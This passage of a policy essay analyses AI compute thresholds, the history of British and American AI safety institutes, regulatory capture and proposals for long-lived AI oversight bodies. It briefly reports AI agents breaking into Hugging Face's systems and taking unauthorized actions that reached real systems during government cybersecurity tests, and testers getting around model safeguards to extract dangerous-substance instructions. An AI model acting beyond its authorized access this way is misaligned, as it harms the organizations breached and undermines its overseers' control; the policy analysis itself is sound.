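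### A fixed limit after twenty years

Suppose that transformative AI comes late because progress is slow, and that computing performance per dollar doubles only every two and a half years. Over twenty years it would double eight times, so a dollar would buy 2^8 = 256 times as much computation. The cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP, which is about $139 million at today's rental prices, would after t years be

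$139 million / 2^(t/2.5)

This is slower than the 30% annual fall in the licensing example.

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Who could pay for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | $14 million | Large AI companies and governments |
| 5 | $35 million | $3.5 million | Well-funded start-ups |
| 10 | $8.7 million | $870,000 | Large universities, banks and hospital groups |
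| 15 | $2.2 million | $220,000 | Many medium-sized companies |
| 20 | $540,000 | $54,000 | Small software companies and university departments |

By the end, reaching the European limit would cost about as much as a new car. Most organizations that could afford this would probably still adapt an existing model instead of training their own, but the limit would no longer separate unusual projects from ordinary ones. If the largest developers spent as much as they do now, they would train models with more than 10^29 FLOP.

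The revenue test would not solve this problem, because it counts a company's entire revenue. A supermarket chain that spent $540,000 on a model to plan its deliveries would be a "large" developer under California's definition and would need a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while a biotechnology start-up with a far more dangerous model and little revenue would have only the lighter duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation.

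A test based on training cost, like the one New York dropped, adjusts to better hardware automatically, because $100 million buys more computation as chips improve. At the assumed rate, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run would drop below $100 million in a little over a year. California's vetoed SB 1047 also used dollar amounts, which the state would have adjusted for inflation, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A cost test would spare the supermarket chain, but it would also miss any dangerous model that had become cheap to train.

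### Dangerous models below the limit

Better training methods cause the opposite problem from cheaper hardware. They let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a model could match today's best and still fall below the limit.

Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If the computation necessary for a given ability halves every h years, an equally capable model will fit under a limit L after

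h × log2(10^27 / L) years

| Computation needed halves every | Fits under 10^26 FLOP after | Fits under 10^25 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17 years | 33 years |
| 2.5 years | 8 years | 17 years |
| 1 year | 3 years | 7 years |

Even in the slowest case, a developer in twenty years could match today's best models with less than 10^26 FLOP, for about $340,000. The first row probably assumes progress that is too slow, since AI is already speeding up research on training methods at Anthropic.

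Whether such a model would still be dangerous depends on the risk. Power companies would have had twenty years to repair the flaws it could exploit, probably with help from much better models. Advice on making a pathogen would not become harmless just because other people had better models, although vaccines and controls on laboratory supplies might improve. The export limit had the same weakness, since a computer that could help design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002, after similar machines had become common.

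A training limit also leaves out the computation used to run a model after training. A model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer or if many copies share the work. A user could let a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP use a hundred times as many tokens on each problem, and California would still treat it as below the limit. California does count further training, such as fine-tuning.

Developers can also stay under the limit through distillation, in which they train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less computation. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that coverage.

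Legislators are probably more likely to correct the first of these failures than the second. If a limit covers too many ordinary models, thousands of companies will have a reason to ask for a higher one, as the computer industry did. All seven changes to the export limit between 1993 and 2002 were increases. If a limit misses dangerous models, nobody will lose money as a result, and the people at risk may not know about it. Each increase made to correct the first failure would also make the second one worse.

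### How many models are above the limits

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP. They expected each year to add more models than the one before.

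The number of models covered depends heavily on the kind of limit. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative limit, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A relative limit would keep a regulator's work manageable, but it would exclude older levels of ability, including levels people once considered dangerous.

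These forecasts cover less than four years and cannot simply be extended to 2046, but a rough calculation shows how large the burden could become. If developers now train 50 models a year above a limit, and that number grows only as fast as performance per dollar, they would train 12,800 a year after twenty years. One official reading a report a week, 45 weeks a year, could handle almost all of today's reports. Handling the reports twenty years later would take about 280 officials.

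According to EconoTimes, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, made a related argument against a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He objected that it was about a hundredth of the computing power used for the leading models and would burden smaller developers. The European threshold is also 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that far below the frontier covers more ordinary models from the start, but it will also take longer to become too high to catch a dangerous one.

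### What the reports would be good for

The case for reporting rules is strongest while governments know little about AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early but leave the public unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that legislators can use later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors lighter regulation, also supports starting with mandatory transparency for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

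Reports could remain useful even if transformative AI came late. A government with twenty years of them would know how fast AI abilities had grown, which tests had failed to predict problems, and whom to call in an emergency. It would also have employed people to read the reports. An office that began collecting reports only after a disaster could not recover most of this information.

Reporting is also cheap at first, but its cost grows relative to the cost of training. Suppose a report takes 500 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, or $75,000. That is about 0.05% of the cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP today. After twenty years it would be 14% of the cost of a run that size, because paperwork does not get cheaper as fast as chips do. AI might write the reports by then, which would cut developers' costs, but the office could also receive many long AI-written reports that few people would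 read.

Collecting information also helps only if it is the right information. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was far above the revenue limit, so the gap was presumably in what the law counted as a reportable incident, and a different computing limit would not have closed it.

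Reporting seems worth the effort for at least the first ten years, when the limits would still cover mostly large organizations. After that, its value would depend on whether someone had changed the limits. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a computing limit as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and having a way to update it. A limit that flagged 12,800 models a year would not help officials decide which ones to examine.

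### Regulating companies instead of models

A law could avoid some of these problems by applying to companies instead of models, for example to every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A billion dollars will still be a large research budget even if chips get 256 times cheaper to use. If spending on AI research grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be only about 2.7 times as large after twenty years, so the number of companies above the limit would probably grow slowly.

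Such a law could also cover activities that a per-model threshold leaves out. Officials could ask how a company protects its models from theft, what its agents do during tests, and how much computation it uses after training. They could require the company to report a break-in without first deciding which model was responsible.

California may be moving partly in this direction. Under recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent checks throughout training, development and use. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, which is more a process inside a company than a property of one model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, mention the similar idea of capping the share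 of its computing power that a company can use for research and development. They report that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, plans to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

LawAI nevertheless thinks that computing limits, together with other measures, are better "at present" than limits based on the developer. A good limit should be clear, measurable and closely related to the risk, and training computation meets those conditions better than a company's size does. Research spending would be harder to measure because companies could label it as something else or divide it among partners. But the case for computing limits is strong only while the most dangerous models are also the ones that take the most computation to train.

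A law for large companies would also change the risk of regulatory capture. It would be less likely to keep newcomers out, which was Stigler's main concern, because it would not apply to them. But the regulator would deal with the same few companies for twenty years, and its staff might come to see AI as those companies do.

The main weakness of regulating companies is that it can miss models like the $340,000 one. If a small group can build something as capable as today's best systems, a law for billion-dollar companies will not cover it, and a fixed computing limit may not either. A government worried about such groups would need to test published models regardless of who built them or how much computing power went into them.

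## What has happened to AI safety institutes since 2023

The first AI safety institutes are now three years old, and their record is the only direct evidence of what becomes of such bodies. That record covers years of fast progress and growing alarm, conditions nearly opposite to those of a long wait. It is still partly useful for predicting a long wait, because both Britain and the United States changed governing party in those years, and an institute that waits two decades will probably go through several such changes.

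### Britain's institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It renamed the taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Soon afterward, a committee chair asked a minister about the "continual name changes", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute, but in February 2025 it changed "Safety" in the name to "Security". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would study crimes such as fraud. This was a mild conversion, because most of what the institute gave up was less relevant to catastrophic risk than what it kept. The fraud work is more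 likely to cause mission drift, since police forces will always have more such work for the institute. The new name also fitted the staff. An encyclopedia article, *AI Security Institute*, lists a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director in early 2026.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the science ministry that set it up. It has also given outside researchers more than £15 million in grants.

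The institute's budget was less secure than this growth suggests. DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on it in the 2025/26 financial year and then £60 million in each of the next four, enough to "maintain current operations". Most other bodies in the plan were to get more money over time. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million in 2029/30 will buy 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025/26. The government promised more money for AI safety in October 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UK Pledges More Funding to Guard Against AI Risks*, 2026). Funding for American civil defense was similarly flat until a crisis.

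Britain's AI safety institute has no founding law, so a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament. The government once seemed likely to change this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes press reports of a bill that would have turned the safety institute into an arm's-length body and made companies' voluntary safety promises binding. By November 2026, Britain still had no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

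### Access that companies can refuse

The institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In 2024, a committee of MPs was "concerned" by suggestions that companies were not providing the early access they had promised at Bletchley, Computer Weekly reported. Access has since improved, and the institute now has agreements with the major developers.

Outsiders cannot check how well those agreements work. When a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3, the AI minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Governments can also restrict access. In July 2026, the committee that had raised the concern about early access in 2024 cited American restrictions on the latest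 models from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that Britain might not be able to rely on its allies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

Early access does not give the institute control over a release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the House of Lords saying that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch. Some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed only that the institute had tested both models. The release may have been reasonable, since testers can find some way around almost any model's safeguards, and Anthropic may have fixed the worst weaknesses first. But if the institute had thought the model too dangerous, it could only have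 tried to persuade Anthropic not to release it.

The institute's own tests have gone wrong as well. Over four days in July 2026, agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions in 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests, and some reached real systems (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). The institute found no resulting harm and published what had happened. Under Carpenter and Lewis's model of agency closure, this would be an agency failure and should have made closure more likely. Instead, the incident added to the pressure for stronger rules on AI. Politicians seem to take such a mishap more as proof of the danger than of the tester's incompetence, at least while the public is alarmed.

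### Should the institute have legal powers?

For most of the AI Security Institute's life, the government declined to give it statutory powers. Asked about such powers in July 2025, the minister Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. Narayan gave much the same answer in January 2026 when asked about delaying a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

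The incidents of the summer weakened that position. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. It said the AI Security Institute had excellent technical skills but no connection to enforcement, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In late September, Narayan wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A month later, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

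*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on November 18 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wanted the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

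The institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee the next day, and the MP who questioned him published the transcript (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors stressed their uncertainty but thought that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They gave no date in the passages Burnham read, which was prudent because a warning without a year cannot expire in the way that worries Ord.

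Burnham answered with four principles. Humans should stay in control of AI at every level, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' claims, and AI should serve good purposes. None of these principles would itself give the institute legal powers, though Burnham suggested the experts might work inside the laboratories. He also credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding the institute and called it a "global asset".

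The case for giving safety institutes legal powers gets stronger if transformative AI comes late. Developers cooperate now partly because they want to look responsible and avoid harsher laws. After ten uneventful years, they might have little reason to hand over an unreleased model, and an institute without legal powers could not compel them to.

Giving the institute powers would have drawbacks too. Companies may talk less openly to a body that can punish them, and some researchers who would join a government laboratory would not join a regulator. By Stigler's reasoning, a power to block products would also make the institute worth capturing. The most advanced American models are outside Britain's jurisdiction until someone offers them there, so a British order to hand one over would mostly be a threat to close the British market. The committee's separation of testing from decisions seems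 a sensible compromise. The institute could have a right to test, while a minister or a separate regulator decided what to do about the results.

### The American institute's three names

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. The Biden administration put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Commerce Department that mostly develops measurements and voluntary standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

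In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was to keep testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but also to assess foreign competitors' models and resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. That autumn it published an evaluation that found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. This was a clearer conversion than Britain's, because the center took on a new goal, helping American companies compete, that can conflict with the old one. For example, the new goal gives the center a reason to publish the flaws of Chinese models before those of American ones.

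By October 2026 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) writes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, though some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the label as part of an effort to improve the technology's image. The label could cause confusion later, because a law giving the center new duties "once superintelligence exists" would be hard to apply if the government already used the term for all chatbots.

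*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found the center in poor condition that November. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's and about 7% of the cost of one training run at California's reporting threshold. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the standards institute was filling in. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

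Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the administration will alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think the center, a small office deep inside the Commerce Department, could gain influence, and perhaps money, if the president's staff paid attention to it.

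A testing body can be close to a political leader and still warn the public. Britain's institute is part of the government, and its directors' warning became public a day after it reached the prime minister. An informal link to the White House combined with no public reports is more worrying, because outsiders could not tell whether the American center's advice had changed. If the center starts publishing again, including results that American developers dislike, the optimistic reading will look much more plausible.

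A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law, authorize $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The bill had evidently not become law by November, when the center still had its old budget and did not have the name the bill proposed.

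Support for the center was also growing in the Senate. In October, a Democratic and a Republican senator urged the administration to give it more staff and have it write measurable safety standards, including standards for keeping AI agents inside their test environments (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Testing was still voluntary, and the government had not published the testing agreement it said it had reached with the companies.

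### Does this count as survival?

By Lewis's rule, the American center has survived. It has been renamed twice and some of its functions have changed, but it is still in the Commerce Department and officially responsible for testing models. If the White House formally took over the center, renamed it and gave it a different job, Lewis would count it as terminated, even if the same people kept testing the same models.

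The rule doesn't capture most of what has happened to the center. Gray's method of comparing an organization with its own past would probably show a decline, since the center published evaluations in 2025 and had stopped by the following summer. Even that decline is uncertain, because the center may be doing good work in secret.

Both institutes are still open, which is also unsurprising. At the average American closure rate of 3.8% a year, an agency has an 89% chance of lasting three years, and two agencies with independent risks have about an 80% chance of both lasting that long. The American center's survival is somewhat more informative because, since January 2025, it has faced two conditions that Lewis linked to closure and has had no statute to protect it. Those conditions are a president from the other party and one party's control of both the presidency and Congress. The Democrats'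 midterm victory will end that control in January 2027.

### Other countries and the network

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, formed an international network of safety institutes in 2024. The network first met in San Francisco that November, and its members have since run joint tests, partly to learn whether they get the same results from the same model. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped the word from their own names within the previous year.

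Japan and South Korea still called theirs safety institutes when the network dropped "safety" from its name. Japan's belongs to a government-backed technology agency and mainly writes guidance on testing. South Korea's is part of a state research institute, and its founders stressed that it would support companies, not regulate them. Unlike the British and American bodies, it has a basis in law, because the country's AI act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute.

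The European Union's AI Office has the most power. It applies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing and fine a developer that refuses.

| Body | Founded | Legal footing | Can it demand a model for testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Part of the government, with no founding law | No |
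| US center, now on its third name | November 2023 | Part of the Commerce Department; a bill would write it into law | No |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Hosted by a government-backed technology agency | No |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute; a national AI law provides for it | No |
| European Union's AI Office | 2024 | Part of the European Commission; the AI Act sets its main tasks | Yes, through the Commission |

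The Commission's powers are only a few months old. If developers stop giving voluntary access to their models during a long wait for transformative AI, the Commission should still be able to test them, while institutes that rely on voluntary access would not.

### Signs of capture

People have worried about capture from the start but have disagreed about who would capture whom. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that developers of open and closed models were each seeking favorable rules, and called for better governance of the institute. It also warned of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" and argued that the debate concentrated too much on catastrophe, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Some critics in 2024 thought the institute might adopt too many of the laboratories'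 fears, but by 2026 the common complaint was that it could not stop the laboratories.

Staff move in both directions between the institutes and AI companies. The British institute advertises that its senior people include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (AI Security Institute). Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the American institute. Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser, helped organize the Bletchley meeting. In September 2026, the chair of a Commons committee said he had a "clear conflict of interest" because he was taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

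None of this proves much by itself. Few people outside the laboratories know how to test an advanced model, and some staff leave for government because the laboratories worry them. The danger builds gradually, as hiring from the laboratories makes what Moss and Carpenter call cultural capture more likely. An official who hopes to work for a company in two years may also hesitate to embarrass it now.

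OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. Both captured agencies and useful ones usually have this kind of backing from industry. A company may want a competent tester because a rival's accident would damage the whole industry, or it may want a weak federal tester in place of something stricter. Obernolte's second, broader draft would combine a statute for the center with limits on many state AI laws, so a developer could support the statute to get the limits. One way to tell these motives apart would be to see whether the company still supported the center if Congress let the center demand models from developers, or if the state laws stayed in force.

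There is little empirical research on capture in AI policy. In 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen of them said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which fits corrosive capture better than Stigler's account of companies using rules against rivals. These are informed beliefs, though, and cannot establish that an institute changed a finding to please a company.

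Evidence of capture would have to come from disagreements, because cooperation and capture look alike as long as the institute and the company agree. Suppose an institute tests twenty models in a year and its draft reports find serious problems in eight, but after the companies comment, the final reports find serious problems in only three. If the companies corrected real mistakes in the other five cases, the institute was cooperating properly. If the institute could give no technical reason for the changes, and all five models came from developers that had threatened to withdraw access, it would be hard to call that anything but capture. An auditor could check this every year if the institute kept its drafts, the companies' comments and a list of refused requests. Outsiders can't make this kind of check in Britain because the government has not said who grants access.

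The American center may have stopped publishing reports because companies complained, the White House preferred silence, the findings were too sensitive, or too many staff had left. Only the first explanation would be industry capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and so far there is no public evidence for it.

Independence from industry can also reduce accountability to Parliament. In September 2026, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the British institute's director that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. It may have been busy, but it needs support in Parliament more than most bodies do because it has no founding law.

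### Why alarm is a poor guide to quiet years

Since 2023, AI safety institutes have found it unusually easy to recruit and get attention. Researchers joined the British institute to work on new models before almost anyone else saw them. If capabilities stalled, the work would be less attractive, and the institute might age as Downs predicted.

Public alarm has also not been enough to protect an institute. The American center lost a director and stopped publishing in the same months that AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. The public was alarmed in both countries, but the British government was planning to make AI safety the center of its G20 presidency, while Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". The wishes of the government in office seem to explain the difference between the two bodies better than the amount of danger does. If so, supporters of an institute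 facing a long wait cannot count on incidents to save it, but the institute could survive a quiet decade under sympathetic ministers.

The record on changes of governing party is more likely to carry over. In both countries, the incoming party kept the institute but renamed it, and in the United States it also changed the institute's goals. Two cases are very few, but more will come soon. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and Britain must hold an election by August of that year. Both institutes will then be five years old, about the age at which closures peaked in Carpenter and Lewis's data, and the British one will be in the last year of its current budget plan.

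## Proposals for institutions that can wait

Hardly anyone in the AI policy debate publicly objects to governments testing advanced models, but people disagree about what else to build before they know whether a catastrophe is coming. Some want capable agencies with few rules. Others would rather protect hospitals and power grids than try to control the technology. Still others think that institutions built this early will mostly do harm.

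### Capable agencies with few rules

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well at short notice. They start from four premises: transformative AI might arrive within ten years, its abilities and dangers are very uncertain, its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and a competent agency takes years to build. If governments waited for proof, they would therefore start too late, but any detailed rules they wrote now would probably be wrong.

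The proposals include reporting and transparency duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing and better security at AI companies. Agencies would also hire more experts than their present work requires, as a reserve for emergencies. The proposals exclude broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents.

Winter and Bullock say these measures would place a negligible burden on companies. The burden would start out negligible, but it would stay so for twenty years only if a regulator kept updating the definition of a covered model, as they propose. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. If each company sent four reports a year and each report took $75,000 of staff time, the total would be $1.5 million a year. But after twenty years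 of cheaper chips, a fixed computing limit could cover 12,800 models a year, and reporting on each once would cost $960 million a year at the same $75,000 per report. Updating the definition would prevent most of this increase.

Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, estimates that the American testing center would need about $84 million a year to do its job well. Over twenty years that is $1.68 billion, or about $5 per American. Winter and Bullock argue that even if money spent on a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, the other 5% would justify it "a thousand times over". For that to be literally true of the center, its benefit if it helped would have to be

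$1.68 billion × 1,000 / 0.05 = $33.6 trillion

A thousandfold return may be hard to defend, since it would be worth roughly what the United States produces in a year. The spending itself is easy to defend over twenty years, because it would break even with a benefit of only $33.6 billion, which is plausible for a body that might prevent one very large cyberattack.

The conclusion that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" is harder to defend. It gives no way to choose between a budget of $84 million and one of $840 million, just as comparing civil defense to insurance gave Congress no way to decide how much to spend on it. Political effort is also scarcer than money, and no government can treat one subject as an emergency for twenty years. The reserve of surplus experts may be the hardest part to keep, since people with other offers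 are unlikely to stay in a job that gives them too little to do.

The ten-year premise is the weak point if transformative AI comes late. Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress leveled off and transformative AI was clearly not coming soon. Bullock (2026) later loosened the premise to about fifteen years and wrote that "even a small chance" was enough. But the case for building now depends on not knowing the date, because if everyone knew that transformative AI would arrive in 2050, the years it takes to build agencies would only be a reason to start in the early 2040s.

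Critics also worry that a capable agency will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock reply that testing and information-gathering are hard to abuse and that elected politicians can supervise the agency. This answers the worry fairly well for a safety institute, but less well for a body that can already block products. A harder problem, raised by a reader of Bullock's essay, is deciding when to use the powers a government has prepared. After fifteen quiet years, the officials who have to decide may never have faced a serious case.

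### Slow change and resilience

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, persuading people to use them and reorganizing workplaces around them. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factories gained much from it only when their owners redesigned them around production lines.

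Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose most attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI, including licensing and bans on freely downloadable models. Such limits get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and a country that relies on them has few other defenses when they fail. Early rules can also set categories that make little sense later. For example, a law that classifies all AI in insurance as high-risk treats a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that rejects claims.

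"AI as Normal Technology" sorts its proposals by whether they would still help if AI turned out not to be normal. Technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help in either case. Open models and competing regulators would help if AI is normal, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The first group overlaps heavily with Winter and Bullock's list, although Winter and Bullock disagree with the paper about how fast AI will change the world. A safety institute that limited itself to the measures on both lists would be less likely to lose its supporters each time the forecasts changed.

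*AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this risk, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". In that case, a government that relied entirely on their view would have prepared for the wrong future.

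Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, that their argument about slow adoption also doesn't apply to attackers. A criminal can use a new model without reorganizing a company. Their case for tolerating widely available models depends instead on defenders benefiting at least as much as attackers. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human, and free access to them has mostly helped defenders. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and small government offices to be in real danger because they lack the staff to defend themselves.

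The reply also gives a test for "extraordinary" government action. Such action restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those not directly responsible for it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing statute does the first two, so by this test it needs much stronger justification than a safety institute without powers, which does none of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. Building it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Politicians also have little electoral reason to fund it, since Healy and Malhotra found that disaster preparedness won presidents no detectable votes. A quiet decade would probably make this worse. Governments could plausibly use Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to reject controls and then never pay for resilience.

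By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took recursive self-improvement seriously enough to found an organization that would, among other things, measure progress toward it (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology, and they want serious reform of existing institutions. They are now closer to Winter and Bullock than the 2025 essay was, at least on the need for early warning.

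### Safety work without a finishing date

Forecasts would matter less if safety work never ended. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper argues that people who ask the common question "What are your timelines?" wrongly assume there will be one critical moment at which humanity succeeds or fails. If people survive the arrival of transformative AI, either one group will monopolize it or it will spread. Casper thinks monopoly is unlikely, partly because no country used nuclear weapons to take over the world in the 1940s. If AI spreads, some people who control it will be reckless or malicious, so making AI obey its operators will not be enough.

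Casper mainly compares AI with nuclear technology. Bombs and power plants reliably do what their operators want, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war because of how governments behave. Casper therefore prioritizes government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness.

This argument is convenient for an institution facing a long wait because it doesn't depend on anything happening by a particular date. But an institution with no end date also has no natural occasion to show that it is still needed. Downs expected old bureaus to widen their scope and put their own survival first, and a permanent mission would make both easier.

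The strongest objection comes from a reader who thinks the dangerous period will last "a few decades at most", after which systems much smarter than people will solve, or at least completely change, today's coordination problems. Casper replied that this view assumes a small group will take control, which the reader denied. They did not settle the point, but it makes little practical difference to a government deciding whether to fund an institute until 2050, because a few decades is already longer than most American agencies last.

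Another reader objected that technical work is still essential, because a government cannot make laboratories follow safe practices that nobody has invented. That seems right, and Casper agrees that such practices should exist. An institute planning for a long wait would therefore need both researchers who keep developing new methods and officials who know how to respond to a disaster.

### The case against building early

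*AI Regulation is Unsafe* makes the most direct case that AI institutions can do net harm. It argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense, so rules against misuse will include many costly ones. It also argues that no government is politically ready to regulate AI systems that pursue their own goals. On this view, a larger agency would mostly write bad rules about ordinary products.

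History offers some support. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They also think overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American controls on encryption software, which officials feared criminals would use. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

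A more moderate version, Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), accepts that AI is risky but asks whether a proposed rule applies at the point where the risk arises. Other opponents want proof first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a letter in which members of Congress from California opposed a state AI bill because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Waiting for proof is reasonable when the first accidents are small, but it works badly if the first clear proof is a catastrophe. The lack of proof is also a better argument against licensing than against an institute that would gather the evidence.

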